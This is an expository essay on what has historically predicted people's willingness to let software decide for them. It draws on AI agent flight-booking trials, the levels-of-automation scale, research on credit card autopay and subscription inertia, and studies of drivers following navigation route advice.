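# What historically predicts how much people will let software decide for them

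## What it means to let software decide, and how acceptance is measured

Delegation to software means letting a program make or carry out a choice without the person making it each time. The practice is much older than current AI. Banks pay customers' bills automatically, navigation systems pick drivers' routes, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. More recently, companies have begun to sell AI agents, which can answer questions and also take actions with tools, such as buying a ticket or sending a message. The earlier shifts offer a reference class for predicting how far people will let such agents decide about their health, money, work or relationships. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting estimate.

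Comparing the cases requires specifying how much the software decides. "People let software book their flights" could describe a traveller who chooses from a list of fares, or one whose software picks the destination and books the ticket without asking her.

### From advice to full delegation

The least a traveller can accept from software is advice: she asks an assistant for cheap flights, reads the results, and either buys a ticket herself or ignores them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this consultation, because the user keeps the final decision, and counts it as delegation when the user lets the AI's output stand. That definition of delegation is broad, since someone who looks at every suggestion and accepts each one is still deciding every time. But a traveller who has habitually taken the top result for forty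 trips in a row, without looking at the second, has come close to delegating, even though she never changed a setting.

When a person must approve each action, the software does all the work up to the commitment and then waits for approval. Four companies, including Mastercard and the booking network Travelport, completed a live purchase this way in November 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). An AI agent searched for a flight, and it booked the flight, paid and obtained the ticket only after the traveller had approved the exact booking and its price. Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so a mismatch would have stopped the payment, and any further purchase needed a new approval. The companies presented the purchase as a demonstration and gave no date for a public launch.

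With standing permission, the traveller sets a rule once and the software acts on it later without waiting for her approval, perhaps while she is asleep. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google launched with more than 60 partners in September 2025, uses separate digital documents for single approvals and standing permission. A "closed" mandate authorises one finalised checkout, while an "open" mandate records limits, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment, within which the agent may buy on its own. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a payment company's guide for merchants, gives this example: "Purchase this one-way flight when price drops below €300." The traveller signs once, the agent watches the fare and buys, and she receives a confirmation that she can dispute. A dispute is a form of recourse, meaning what a person can recover when the software errs. An override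 is the power to stop, change or reverse what the software does. Here it would mean withdrawing the permission before the fare drops or cancelling the ticket afterwards.

Under full delegation, the traveller has no practical part in the choice. A software assistant reads her calendar, works out that she needs a flight to a meeting in Rome, buys one, and buys another when the airline cancels the first. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) call the user at this extreme an observer, who can read the activity log and shut the agent down but cannot redirect it.

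How much the user delegates varies separately from all this. Worldline's traveller has fixed the flight and the price and leaves only the moment of purchase to the agent. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported another example from the protocol's launch. The user supplies dates, a location and a budget, and the agent books both travel and lodging once it finds a combination that fits. Both are standing permissions, but the second also lets the agent choose the airline, the departure time, the number of stops and the lodging.

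Some evidence suggests that travellers resist letting software decide when they have to pay. In the survey behind Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), most were content to let AI look for the cheapest ticket but wanted to decide for themselves when it came time to pay. Europeans were more sceptical than people elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, similarly quotes Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan, as saying that the "trust bar" rises as soon as people commit money. Travelport sells the systems behind such bookings, and Jordan was speaking in a sponsored series, so this is a seller's impression of buyers. The survey records what travellers say, which may differ from what they do.

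### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers faced the same problem of description decades ago, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats it as the first in a series of scales that continues with the levels of driving automation and, more recently, scales for AI agents. Most researchers cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below adds flight examples and the last column to that version.

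| Level | What the software does | In a flight booking | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller phones the airline | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every flight to Rome | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the 9.40 | Advice |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It buys the 9.40 after she confirms | Approval of each action |
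| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It buys in an hour unless she objects | Standing permission with an override |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It buys and sends a receipt | Standing permission, if she can still cancel |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The purchase appears if she opens the log | Full delegation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the software selects the event for notice | It reports only purchases it classes as unusual | Full delegation |
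| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | It buys and reports nothing | Full delegation |

The levels match the steps only roughly. At level 7, whether the traveller can override the software's decision depends as much on the fare rules as on the software, since with a non-refundable ticket she can only learn from the receipt what has happened. From level 8 upwards she may keep a formal right to cancel, but it is of little use if she does not know there is anything to cancel. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI systems, uses a similar four-part division, from pure assistance up to software that can finish tasks without a human under normal conditions.

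Parasuraman and colleagues added that a system can have different levels of automation for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A price-comparison site automates the first two almost completely and leaves the other two to the traveller. A single number for a whole product therefore does not show these differences.

The scale has also served as a rule for designers. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Whether the public would set the same limit is a separate, empirical question.

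Feng and colleagues focused instead on the role of the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or reaches an action serious enough to need sign-off, so the agent has far more latitude than one that must ask before every purchase. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user at each step. If they are right, better software will not by itself move people to higher levels in the table.

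### Trusting a system and letting it decide

Trust and delegation tend to go together. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people worked through grammar, travel-planning and image-question tasks with a simulated AI, and their beliefs about its accuracy were a better predictor of whether they accepted its output than their confidence in themselves. Still, a person can have one without the other. The traveller may be sure that the agent would find a good flight but want to choose anyway, because she likes planning trips or because only she knows what she would pay to avoid a dawn departure. She may also doubt the agent but use it anyway, because her employer insists or she has no free evening for searching.

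Trust can also mean a person's exposure to a system rather than her opinion of it. In March 2026 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo separated trust handoff from decision handoff, a distinction that *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* takes up. A person hands off trust by putting an AI system in a position to do her serious harm if it acted against her. She hands off decisions by letting it choose, or by formally approving everything but in practice accepting whatever it proposes. Kokotajlo had whole societies and very powerful AI in mind, but the distinction also applies to buying a plane ticket. A traveller who gives an agent her passport scan, card number and email password, but carefully checks every booking, has handed over a lot of trust and hardly any decisions. One who lets it pick any refundable flight, using a prepaid card holding €300, has handed over the choice of flight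 but little trust.

Engineers can reduce what people risk by using an agent without changing who makes the decision. FinWave Japan reported that in the November trial, a separate company held the card number in its vault and the agent never saw it. The traveller still made the decision. A rise in agent bookings after a safeguard like this would not show that people think better of agents, since they may just have less to lose.

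### Four measures of acceptance

Claims about how widely people accept a piece of automation usually rest on one of four measures: the share of people who have switched it on, the share of decisions it makes, how often people override it, and whether they keep it. These can move in different directions, as some invented figures show.

Let 1,000 travellers book ten flights each in a year, 10,000 in all. Of these travellers, 600 switch on an agent that can buy tickets without asking, so adoption is 60%. But they use it sparingly, for the routine trip home, and choose their other flights themselves. Of their 6,000 bookings the agent makes 1,000, which is a tenth of the total. In general,

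share of decisions = adoption × share of adopters' decisions that the software makes × (decisions per adopter ÷ decisions per person overall)

and here that is 0.60 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.10. The last term matters when adopters are unusually active. If 100 business travellers book 60 flights each and delegate every one, while 900 other people book four each by hand, adoption is only 10%, yet software makes 6,000 of 9,600 bookings, or about 62%.

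In the earlier example of the 600, travellers might reverse 50 of the agent's 1,000 bookings, an override rate of 5%. Forty of those reversals come from 200 dissatisfied users, who handed over 200 bookings in total. At the end of the year these users switch the agent off, and everyone else keeps using it.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| People with the agent switched on | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
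| Bookings the agent makes | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) |
| Agent bookings that travellers reverse | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |
| First-year users who keep it on | Not yet known | 400 of 600 (67%) |

A company that published only its override rate could report a fourfold improvement in a year when a third of its users left. A low rate also does not show that the remaining users are satisfied. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which disengaged users approve actions carelessly, and the FAA standard warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting automated decisions without cross-checking them. Retention has a similar weakness, because a traveller who ignores the agent but never turns it off still counts as having kept it.

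All four numbers measure observed delegation, meaning what records show people letting software do. A survey such as the one in Realtid measures stated willingness, so it cannot fill in any row of the table. Neither can a test of the software. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent with no help, then with increasing user involvement until it passes a set threshold. That would show how much help the agent needs, while the four numbers measure how much freedom people give it.

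### Candidate predictors

Nine features of a situation might explain why people hand over some decisions and keep others. One is the *default*, which is what happens if the person does nothing. If an employer's travel site buys the recommended ticket unless the traveller objects, more people will probably fly on that ticket than if they had to request it, and the adoption figure will include people who simply did nothing as well as those who approved. *Tedium and frequency* should also favour delegation, because someone who flies the same route every Monday gains more from a standing rule than someone planning a honeymoon. High *stakes* and low *reversibility* should limit it. People can easily correct a wrong ticket if cancellation is free, but a refund won't make up for the mistake if it causes them to miss a funeral.

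*Visible performance* is how well the software appears to do, which may differ from how well it does. A traveller can check an agent's fare against another search in a minute, but a poor investment may take years to show. People may also reject software that plainly performs better than a human, a preference for human judgment that psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Override* limits the harm from a mistake by letting the person intervene, and *recourse* limits it through a refund or a liable party. AP2's designers list six parties who might have to answer for an agent's bad purchase, from the user to the card issuer, and argue that uncertainty about who is responsible could significantly limit adoption. They have a protocol to promote, but their prediction can be tested.

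People's experience with an AI on one task may affect what they expect of it on another. Biswas and colleagues found that a 10-point rise in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy after one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although its real accuracy differed between tasks. Within a task, participants revised their estimates about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. People who see an assistant correct grammar well could therefore expect it to be somewhat better at planning travel, whether or not it is, and might be slow to revise that expectation.

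*Competition* applies when others delegate first. If their software agents take the cheap seats within seconds, a traveller who books by hand pays more. *Loss of the alternative* applies when software is the only option left, as when an airline closes its phone line and ticket desk.

Theories of technology adoption group several of these features under broader headings, such as expected usefulness. The features are hard to separate in any one case. Frequent purchases, for example, also tend to be cheap and easy to reverse, so a single success cannot show which feature mattered. Cases where delegation stalled despite several favourable features are more informative.

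### When the chooser is an institution

Often developers, employers or sellers, rather than the traveller, decide what an agent may do. Developers decide how much autonomy it can have, and an employer's travel policy may settle which flights it can buy. Campbell (2026) reported in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* that the airline restricts agents because it believes they pose security risks and may break federal transport and aviation rules. A low count of agent bookings on United would then reflect the airline's policy, regardless of what its passengers would have allowed. It is just as easy to overestimate acceptance when an institution installs software that the people affected cannot refuse, because usage can reach 100% without any of them having agreed to it.

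## Automatic bill payment

Automatic bill payment is one of the oldest ways ordinary people have let software spend their money. A customer authorises a company once, and the company then collects each bill from her bank account or card when it falls due. The British call collection from a bank account direct debit, and American card companies call their version autopay. The permission is narrow because the program only follows a rule, but it takes over decisions people used to make every month about whether to pay now and, on a credit card, how much to pay.

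British companies were already collecting money by direct debit in the 1960s. In 1972, American banks opened in California their first automated clearing house, a network for exchanging payment instructions in batches. Insurers and mortgage lenders used such networks in the 1970s to collect preauthorised payments, while bankers forecast a society without cheques.

### How adoption grew

Most figures on automatic payment of US credit cards come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. It put enrolment at 16% in 2018 and 20% in 2020, according to Jialan Wang's *To Pay or Autopay?* (2024). Use nearly doubled between 2015 and 2020, according to PYMNTS's *75% of Consumers Use Autopay for Bills Like Subscriptions and Streaming*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the bureau's data, so the 2015 share was probably a little over 10%. The bureau's latest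 figures, in *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), run to the end of 2024. Automatic payment was much more common in Britain, where more than a third of the cards examined in *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) already used it in 2013 and 2014.

| Date | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Over a third | UK cards in the sample that paid automatically |
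| 2018 | 16% | US accounts with autopay switched on |
| 2020 | 20% | US accounts with autopay switched on |
| 2021 | 18% | Active US accounts that made an automatic payment in the year's last billing cycle |
| 2022 | 20% | The same |
| 2023 | 25% | The same |
| 2024 | 27% | The same |

The apparent fall between 2020 and 2021 probably comes from the change in measure. Enrolment can include customers who owed nothing in December or who paid by hand before the due date. The later series counts only accounts where an automatic payment went through.

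At the end of 2024, 57% of active accounts made a manual payment online or in an app, and 6% paid on paper. So most people who don't use autopay already use the software that would let them set it up. Comfort with technology does not seem to explain who uses autopay either. Cardholders under 25 had 96% of their accounts on a mobile app, compared with about half for those over 65, but their autopay shares were similar, at 25% and 23%. People between those ages used autopay most, at 29%.

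### Who enrols

Income helps predict who pays bills automatically. *Consumer Payment Choice for Bill Payments*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, draws on a 2017 diary in which a representative sample of US adults recorded their payments. People with low incomes were less likely to pay automatically than people with higher incomes, even when those with low incomes had full access to a bank.

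Some people may pay bills by hand because they can't be sure the money will be in their account. An automatic withdrawal happens on its date whether or not the customer's wages have arrived, and if the account is short, she may miss the payment and also owe her bank a fee. Wang cites research by Medina in Brazil, where nudges reduced late card payments but increased overdraft fees. A customer who pays by hand so that she can choose the day may be worried about her balance and have no doubts about the software.

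People also automate some kinds of bills more than others. Automatic payments in the Boston Fed diary were smaller on average than other bill payments, and PYMNTS's headline figure of 75% for bills such as subscriptions is far above the share for credit cards. Subscriptions are usually small and the same every month, so customers know in advance how much will leave their accounts, whereas a card bill can double after a holiday. Cardholders can make the withdrawal more manageable by setting autopay to the minimum payment, the least they can pay without falling behind. The CFPB put the average minimum at $129 in 2024 for general-purpose accounts carrying a balance, while the average cardholder owed about $5,300.

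People's stated payment preferences are a weak guide to how they pay automatic bills. The diarists had named their favourite way of paying bills, such as a debit card or a bank transfer, but often used another. This mismatch was more likely when they paid automatically and less likely when they paid online themselves. It arose partly because companies restrict which methods they accept. The preference concerned the means of payment, so the finding does not show that people automated bills against their will.

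### Refunds, notice and the right to cancel

American law gave people recourse long before card autopay became common. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 requires card companies to investigate billing errors and refund any they find. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, implemented through Regulation E, covers withdrawals from bank accounts. A customer can stop a preauthorised withdrawal by telling her bank at least three business days beforehand, and if the amount varies, she has a right to ten days' notice. If she reports an error within 60 days of the statement, the bank must investigate, and it generally has to credit her account provisionally if it needs more than ten business days. A lender may offer a discount for automatic repayment but may not make it a condition of an ordinary loan, so borrowers can still choose to pay manually.

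The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, offered by participating banks, entitles a customer to a full and immediate refund from her bank if the company or the bank makes a mistake. The company must give her notice, normally ten working days, before changing the amount or date, and she can cancel at any time through her bank.

Recourse cannot explain the timing of the recent rise in autopay, because Americans had held these rights for more than 35 years when use began to climb from about a tenth of card accounts. It may still have been a precondition for the growth. Testing that would require counts of preauthorised payments from before and after 1978, or a comparable country that never introduced such rights. Britain has a more generous refund and had much higher use, which fits the idea that recourse helps, but direct debit was also older and more familiar there.

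People use these protections. The CFPB found that US cardholders disputed $9.8 billion of charges in 2024 and had $5.9 billion removed from their bills. On general-purpose cards, 40% of disputes were over recurring payments that the customer had cancelled, such as subscriptions and utility bills. The CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2021) named deficiencies in automatic payment processes among the risks to consumers, but the share of accounts on autopay kept rising over the next three years.

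All of these rights deal with payments that go wrong, so they don't help a customer whose instruction works exactly as she set it but costs her money every month.

### What a sign-up screen can do

The best evidence on why people enrol comes from Wang's study of about 63,000 accounts at a financial technology company between 2018 and 2020. The company aimed its credit card mainly at people with low credit scores or short credit histories. Customers' incomes averaged about $44,000 and their credit limits about $1,800.

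The company judged some applicants by their bank transactions and required them to link a bank account to its app. These applicants then saw a few screens offering autopay, which they could turn on with a few more clicks. Everyone else could also enrol, but had not yet linked an account.

The company twice changed how many applicants had to go through this process. Applicants did not know the dates of the changes, so those who applied shortly before and shortly after each one should have been similar. Wang compared these groups using regression discontinuity. Autopay enrolment fell by 19 percentage points when the company cut back the linking requirement and rose by 13 points when it later extended the requirement. Overall, 26% of customers had autopay, and Wang attributes half of all enrolment in the period to this small prompt.

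By comparison, enrolment differed by less than 10 points between the poorest and richest fifths of customers. Income matters, but less than whether the question came up at a convenient moment. Customers on either side of each date had the same product with the same settings, which they could change at any time, yet the difference in enrolment between them lasted at least six to ten months.

The company made signing up for autopay less work and asked customers whether they wanted it, but left it off by default. Once a customer chose autopay, payments continued unless the customer stopped them.

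The second change is weaker evidence than the first because the incomes and credit limits of new customers shifted at about the same time, but adjusting for these and other characteristics barely changed Wang's main results. The data also come from one company with unusually risky borrowers, so the figure of one half can't be assumed to apply to the whole market.

### Fewer missed payments, more interest

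Autopay helps people avoid falling behind on their bills, which is the most obvious reason to use it. In Wang's data, customers fell behind in 17% of months without autopay and 6% of months with it. Evidence from the first change suggests that autopay also kept some debts from getting bad enough for the lender to write off, but the second change showed no reliable effect on write-offs.

However, many customers set autopay to the minimum. Wang estimated that enrolment raised the likelihood of paying exactly the minimum by 20 to 29 percentage points, more than doubling the baseline rate. This effect persisted for at least ten months, but the effect on full payments faded. The 2024 version of Wang's paper calls the evidence on average payments inconclusive. An earlier version, *To Pay or Autopay?* (2022), reported that autopay reduced the share of the balance paid by 8 to 17 percentage points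 among accounts that the lender had not written off, and newspapers repeated that figure.

Sakaguchi and colleagues found a clearer effect in Britain. Their records came from card companies with 40% of the UK market and covered up to 23 months of payments per card. About 5% of the cards switched to automatic payment during that time, nearly half of them to automatic payment of the minimum. Those cardholders then missed about 1% of payments, down from 12%, but the share of months in which they paid only the minimum rose from 19% to 52%. They could still have paid extra by hand, as many had done before, but they mostly stopped.

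This can leave someone worse off, as in the case of a cardholder who owes $2,000 at 29% interest and buys nothing more on the card. She pays $100 a month by hand but forgets once a year, and each time the company adds a $30 late fee to her balance. To avoid the fees, she considers autopay. Her minimum payment is $35 or the month's interest plus 1% of the balance, whichever is greater. The last row below uses the CFPB's calculation for a debt on these terms.

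| How she pays | Time to clear the debt | Interest | Late fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 by hand, forgetting once a year | 34 months | About $920 | $90 |
| $100 automatically | 28 months | About $770 | $0 |
| The minimum automatically | Almost 10 years | Over $3,000 | $0 |

A cardholder who switches from paying $100 a month to minimum autopay avoids $90 in fees but pays over $2,000 more in interest. Her first automatic payment is about $68, which looks close enough to the old $100, but the payments shrink as the balance does. A fixed $100 payment would suit her best, but US cards generally let customers automate only the minimum or the full balance. British cards also allow a fixed sum.

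It is hard to generalise from such an example to the whole market because people who switch to the minimum may already plan to pay less. Sakaguchi and colleagues first matched 3,311 switching cards with similar cards that did not switch, and estimated that switching cut payments by about 40%, or £148 a month. The 40% comes from a coefficient of −0.4 in a logarithmic model, which strictly means a fall of about a third. They then used the rate of switching in a cardholder's neighbourhood to predict her own, assuming that people copy their neighbours. That gave a larger effect, of about 42% after the same correction. Other causes could still affect both estimates. A cardholder who has just lost her job may look the same as her match until the month she switches, and a local factory closure could raise switching and cut payments across a whole neighbourhood.

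The widely cited figure of 8% comes from a simulation built on the same data. The researchers modelled cardholders over 24 months, starting from a balance of £1,330. Some paid as real switchers had before the change and others as switchers had afterwards, with late fees for missed payments. The researchers estimated that cards with a spell on minimum autopay would have incurred 19.8% less in interest and fees without it, a saving equal to 8.4% of all interest and fees on UK cards. These percentages imply that such cards carried about 42% of the market's interest and fees, so the 8.4% figure depends heavily on this group's share of the debt.

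Wang's earlier version describes a 2018 randomised field study that points the other way. Adams and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the British paper, steered cardholders away from minimum autopay and found no effect on overall spending or balances. Random assignment accounts for people's prior plans more directly than matching does, so 8% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. The evidence for the drop in missed payments is much stronger.

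The payment screen affects how much people pay even when they pay by hand. In an online experiment, Sakaguchi and colleagues showed 699 people an imaginary credit card bill of £977 and asked how much they would pay. Leaving out the minimum payment raised the average answer from £447 to £535. Asking first whether they wanted to pay in full raised it from £438 to £545. A card company therefore influences the amount before and after a customer sets up automatic payment, and it earns interest when the customer chooses a low amount.

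### Subscriptions that outlast their use

Subscriptions give clearer evidence of why people leave an automatic payment running. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the subscription company her new details, so doing nothing that month ends the subscription instead of renewing it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these replacements to study a sample of about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular US services.

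The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% a month around a card replacement. The drop was similar whether the replacement came 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up, so a sudden change in how much people liked the service is unlikely to explain it. One service lost more than 30% of its original subscribers around the replacement, after months when hardly anyone left.

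Some customers may have moved the subscription to another card, which the researchers could not see. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely after a card was replaced. This is evidence against a wholesale move to other cards, but people could still have moved a single subscription. Of those who stopped paying for two months or more, about a fifth came back, so some of the cancellations were probably accidental.

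To estimate how much this inertia is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues built a model in which subscribers reconsider their subscription only in some months. On average across the services, subscribers had an 18% chance of reconsidering in a given month, so they did so roughly once every five or six months. Sellers' revenue was on average 87% higher than if subscribers had reconsidered every month, with a range from 14% to 230%. At the service with the largest effect, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if subscribers had reconsidered every month.

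In a second model, people pay full attention but find cancelling a nuisance. This model fitted the data nearly as well, with an average gain of about 120%. The card records don't show which explanation is right. The researchers think inattention matters more, partly because other studies that compared the two found the same, and partly because people badly underestimate what they spend on subscriptions. A reminder helps people who have forgotten a subscription, but those put off by a tedious cancellation process need an easier way to cancel. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

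High retention is therefore weak evidence that subscribers still value a service. Similarly, British cardholders rarely switched off autopay once they had started using it, but that is weak evidence that they still valued it.

These estimates don't account for people who decide not to subscribe because they expect they would fail to cancel. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which a European newspaper offered some readers a subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended unless they renewed it. Fewer people signed up when renewal was automatic.

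## Navigation systems and route advice

Route guidance is advice, because the driver has to make every turn and can reject the recommended route at any junction by driving on. An automatic payment, by contrast, goes through unless the customer stops it, and a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot reject a route by driving on. Still, a driver in an unfamiliar city may follow every instruction. Researchers have been measuring both how often drivers ask for routes and how often they follow them since about 1990.

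### The Berlin trial

LISB, a trial in West Berlin, equipped several hundred cars with a Siemens system that exchanged infrared signals with beacons at nearly 250 junctions. From May 1989, the system gave drivers routes based on average travel times. In January 1990 it switched to current travel times reported by the equipped cars.

*Questionnaire Survey of Users of the Dynamic LISB System* (Joint and Bonsall, 1990) describes the last of three surveys of private drivers in the LISB trial. The 86 drivers who replied, in summer 1990, had used the live version of the system for about six months.

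| Drivers who | In familiar areas | In unfamiliar areas |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked for advice | 27% | 52% |
| Almost always followed all of it | 23% | 62% |
| Thought its routes were often worse than their own | 34% | 9% |

Use had fallen slightly since the earlier survey, even though two thirds of the drivers thought the guidance had improved and none thought it had got worse. Joint and Bonsall suspect the novelty was wearing off. They had hoped to check drivers' answers against the central computer's log, but too many of its messages were incomplete or corrupted, so the Berlin figures are all self-reports.

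Drivers most often ignored advice when it seemed to send them in the wrong compass direction, came too late, or told them to leave a normally good road that had no obvious problem that day. They were checking the system against what they knew and could see, which is hard to do in an unfamiliar area. Their low opinion of its routes to work may also have been fair, since researchers measured only small overall time savings in Berlin.

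Bonsall and Joint (1991), in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, used a simulator in which they could calculate how good each piece of advice was. Acceptance closely tracked the quality of the advice, but also depended on how well the driver knew the network, how reliable earlier advice had been, and whether other evidence, such as the behaviour of other drivers, supported the advice. Familiarity with the network therefore seems to matter partly because it lets people recognise bad advice.

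### TravTek in Orlando

The TravTek trial in Orlando, Florida, produced a firmer record because the cars logged what drivers did. For a year from March 1992, General Motors, the American Automobile Association and several public agencies ran 100 cars with a route planner, a screen and a synthesised voice. Avis rented 75 of them to visitors, typically for four to six days. Local residents who drove more than average borrowed others free for about two months. Some cars used live traffic data to plan routes, others planned routes without it, and a control group had only a directory of local services.

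*TravTek Evaluation Rental and Local User Study* (Inman, Fleischman and colleagues, 1996) reports that visitors with a route planner used it on 55% of their trips, while residents used it on 42% (4,483 of 10,595). The gap is narrower than the Berlin answers suggest, though the residents had volunteered for a trial and had a free car. Use declined over time in both groups but did not stop, and visitors who made 40 or more trips still planned over 42% of them with the system.

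The cars with live data could also offer a faster route during a trip, which the driver accepted by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Visitors accepted 23 of 27 recorded offers and residents 8 of 15. On six of the seven occasions when a resident did not accept, the voice was switched off, so the driver may not have noticed the offer. One visitor repeatedly touched the message on the screen, apparently trying to accept, but never pressed the button. These numbers are tiny, but they show that someone reading the log could mistake the effect of a badly placed button for distrust.

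The Federal Highway Administration's *TravTek Global Evaluation and Executive Summary* (1996) reported that the TravTek navigation system saved visitors over seven minutes, and residents over four, in planning a 20-minute trip to an unfamiliar address. It also shortened the drive, but adding live traffic data saved no more time because cars that avoided congestion took longer routes on smaller roads.

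There was a theoretical reason to expect commuters to gain little. Commeignes (1991), in *User Perceived Benefits with Navigation Systems*, imagined a main road that takes 30 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 3,000 cars an hour. With V cars an hour on it, a standard formula gives the travel time in minutes as

T = 30 × [1 + 0.15 × (V ÷ 3,000)⁴]

In a simple example, 5,000 cars an hour choose between a main road and a back route that always takes 40 minutes. When almost no cars have guidance, the main road takes about 65 minutes, so a driver with a guidance device saves 25 minutes by diverting. The saving falls to 13 minutes once 10% of drivers divert, and to one minute at 25%. By then, the people still on the main road have gained nearly as much as those who bought the device. Real savings would be even smaller, because the example assumes that the back route never fills up. Simulations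 from the period gave different results. In one, the advantage had almost vanished when half the cars had guidance, while in another it stayed at 4%.

In this model, competition works against delegation. The more other drivers follow the software, the less a commuter loses by ignoring it.

### Mature systems on ordinary trips

By the 2010s portable navigation systems were common, and novelty could no longer explain much of their use. *The use of navigation systems in naturalistic driving* (2016) followed 21 drivers, recruited through Delft University of Technology, who already used such a system at least once a week. They drove cars fitted with cameras for about a month, and the researchers discarded the first week of data. Drivers had the device on for 300 of 1,306 trips, or 23%. Calculated from the odds reported in the study, drivers used it on about 38% of trips they made only once in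 the period and 12% of trips they repeated. Trip length mattered even more, with use on about 33% of trips over 5 km and only 5% of shorter ones.

Larger field tests found a similar pattern. In *Patterns of use, perceived benefits and reported effects of access to navigation* (Karlsson, Skoglund and colleagues, 2015), 582 drivers in five European countries had navigation systems for six months. Afterwards, 45% of those who answered had used theirs on less than a quarter of their journeys, and one in four had used it on more than three quarters. Asked what they had used it for, 68% named unfamiliar routes or destinations, and only 6% named expected congestion. Age, gender, mileage and earlier experience with navigation made no systematic difference to how much people used it.

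Karlsson and colleagues describe a slight decline in use during the trial, but their pooled figures do not clearly show one. Just over half of drivers used the system on fewer than a quarter of journeys during the trial, compared with 45% after it. Drivers did become less positive on average, and they complained about outdated maps and poorly timed instructions.

*The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate in car navigation systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) examined how closely drivers follow routes they have requested. It compared recommended and actual routes using about 26,000 requests to a Korean navigation service on two days in December 2009. Drivers around Seoul complied 68% of the time at weekday peaks, 73% at other weekday times and 69% at the weekend.

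Compliance was higher on trips under 10 km (75–79%) than on longer ones (65–70%), which surprised the researchers, because people tend to know the roads near home. They attributed the lower compliance on long commutes to awkward access to main roads and bridges. Selection could also explain the difference. If Koreans, like the Delft drivers, seldom switched on guidance for short trips, those who did probably needed it. Longer routes also have more junctions where drivers can leave them. The result is therefore weak evidence against familiarity as a predictor.

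Some of the deviations were mistakes. Weekend deviations clustered near the destination, where drivers missed motorway exits or headed for the wrong landmark. On weekdays, deviations clustered near the start, where many drivers preferred their own way onto the main road. Fujino and colleagues studied four years of GPS tracks in Kyoto and also found deviations at poorly signed junctions and near tourist areas, but they did not know where the drivers had meant to go or whether the drivers had been following the guidance.

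### Why drivers leave the app on and ignore it

For *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, Samson and Sumi (2019) recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in Japan and the Philippines. They then showed the drivers video of the moments when they left the recommended route and asked about them. Drivers set out on a recommended route on 57% of trips and took their usual route on the rest. Only 12 trips had no deviation from the recommendation.

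Drivers who were late took the fastest route whether or not they knew the roads. Otherwise, many would leave a familiar route only if it saved enough time. One man said he would switch to save ten minutes but not two to five. Others refused narrow or badly lit streets, or a toll road when the free road beside it was clear. More accurate travel-time estimates would not remove these differences, because they come from what each driver wants from a route.

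Drivers who ignored the advice usually lost little time. Trips with a single deviation took on average 0.13 minutes longer than the app had estimated for its own route. The average loss was almost 15 minutes in the eight trips with the most deviations, but none of the drivers thought that deviating had made a trip longer.

*Assessing the Impacts of Real-Time GPS Navigation Applications on Trip Routing* (2024) reports a more recent survey of commuters in Broward County, Florida, that also points to a threshold. Most said they would consider a new route if they faced a delay of roughly 15 to 30 minutes on a one-hour trip. Drivers appear to divert less often than they say they would. The survey suggested that they were likely to divert 20–39% of the time, but the study put the actual rate at 1–20%.

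### From the trials to the smartphone

The clearest change was in price. TravTek's drivers said they would pay a median of about $1,000 for such a system in a new car. Phone apps such as Google Maps and Waze are free, so a driver who needs directions twice a month can use them without having to justify a purchase.

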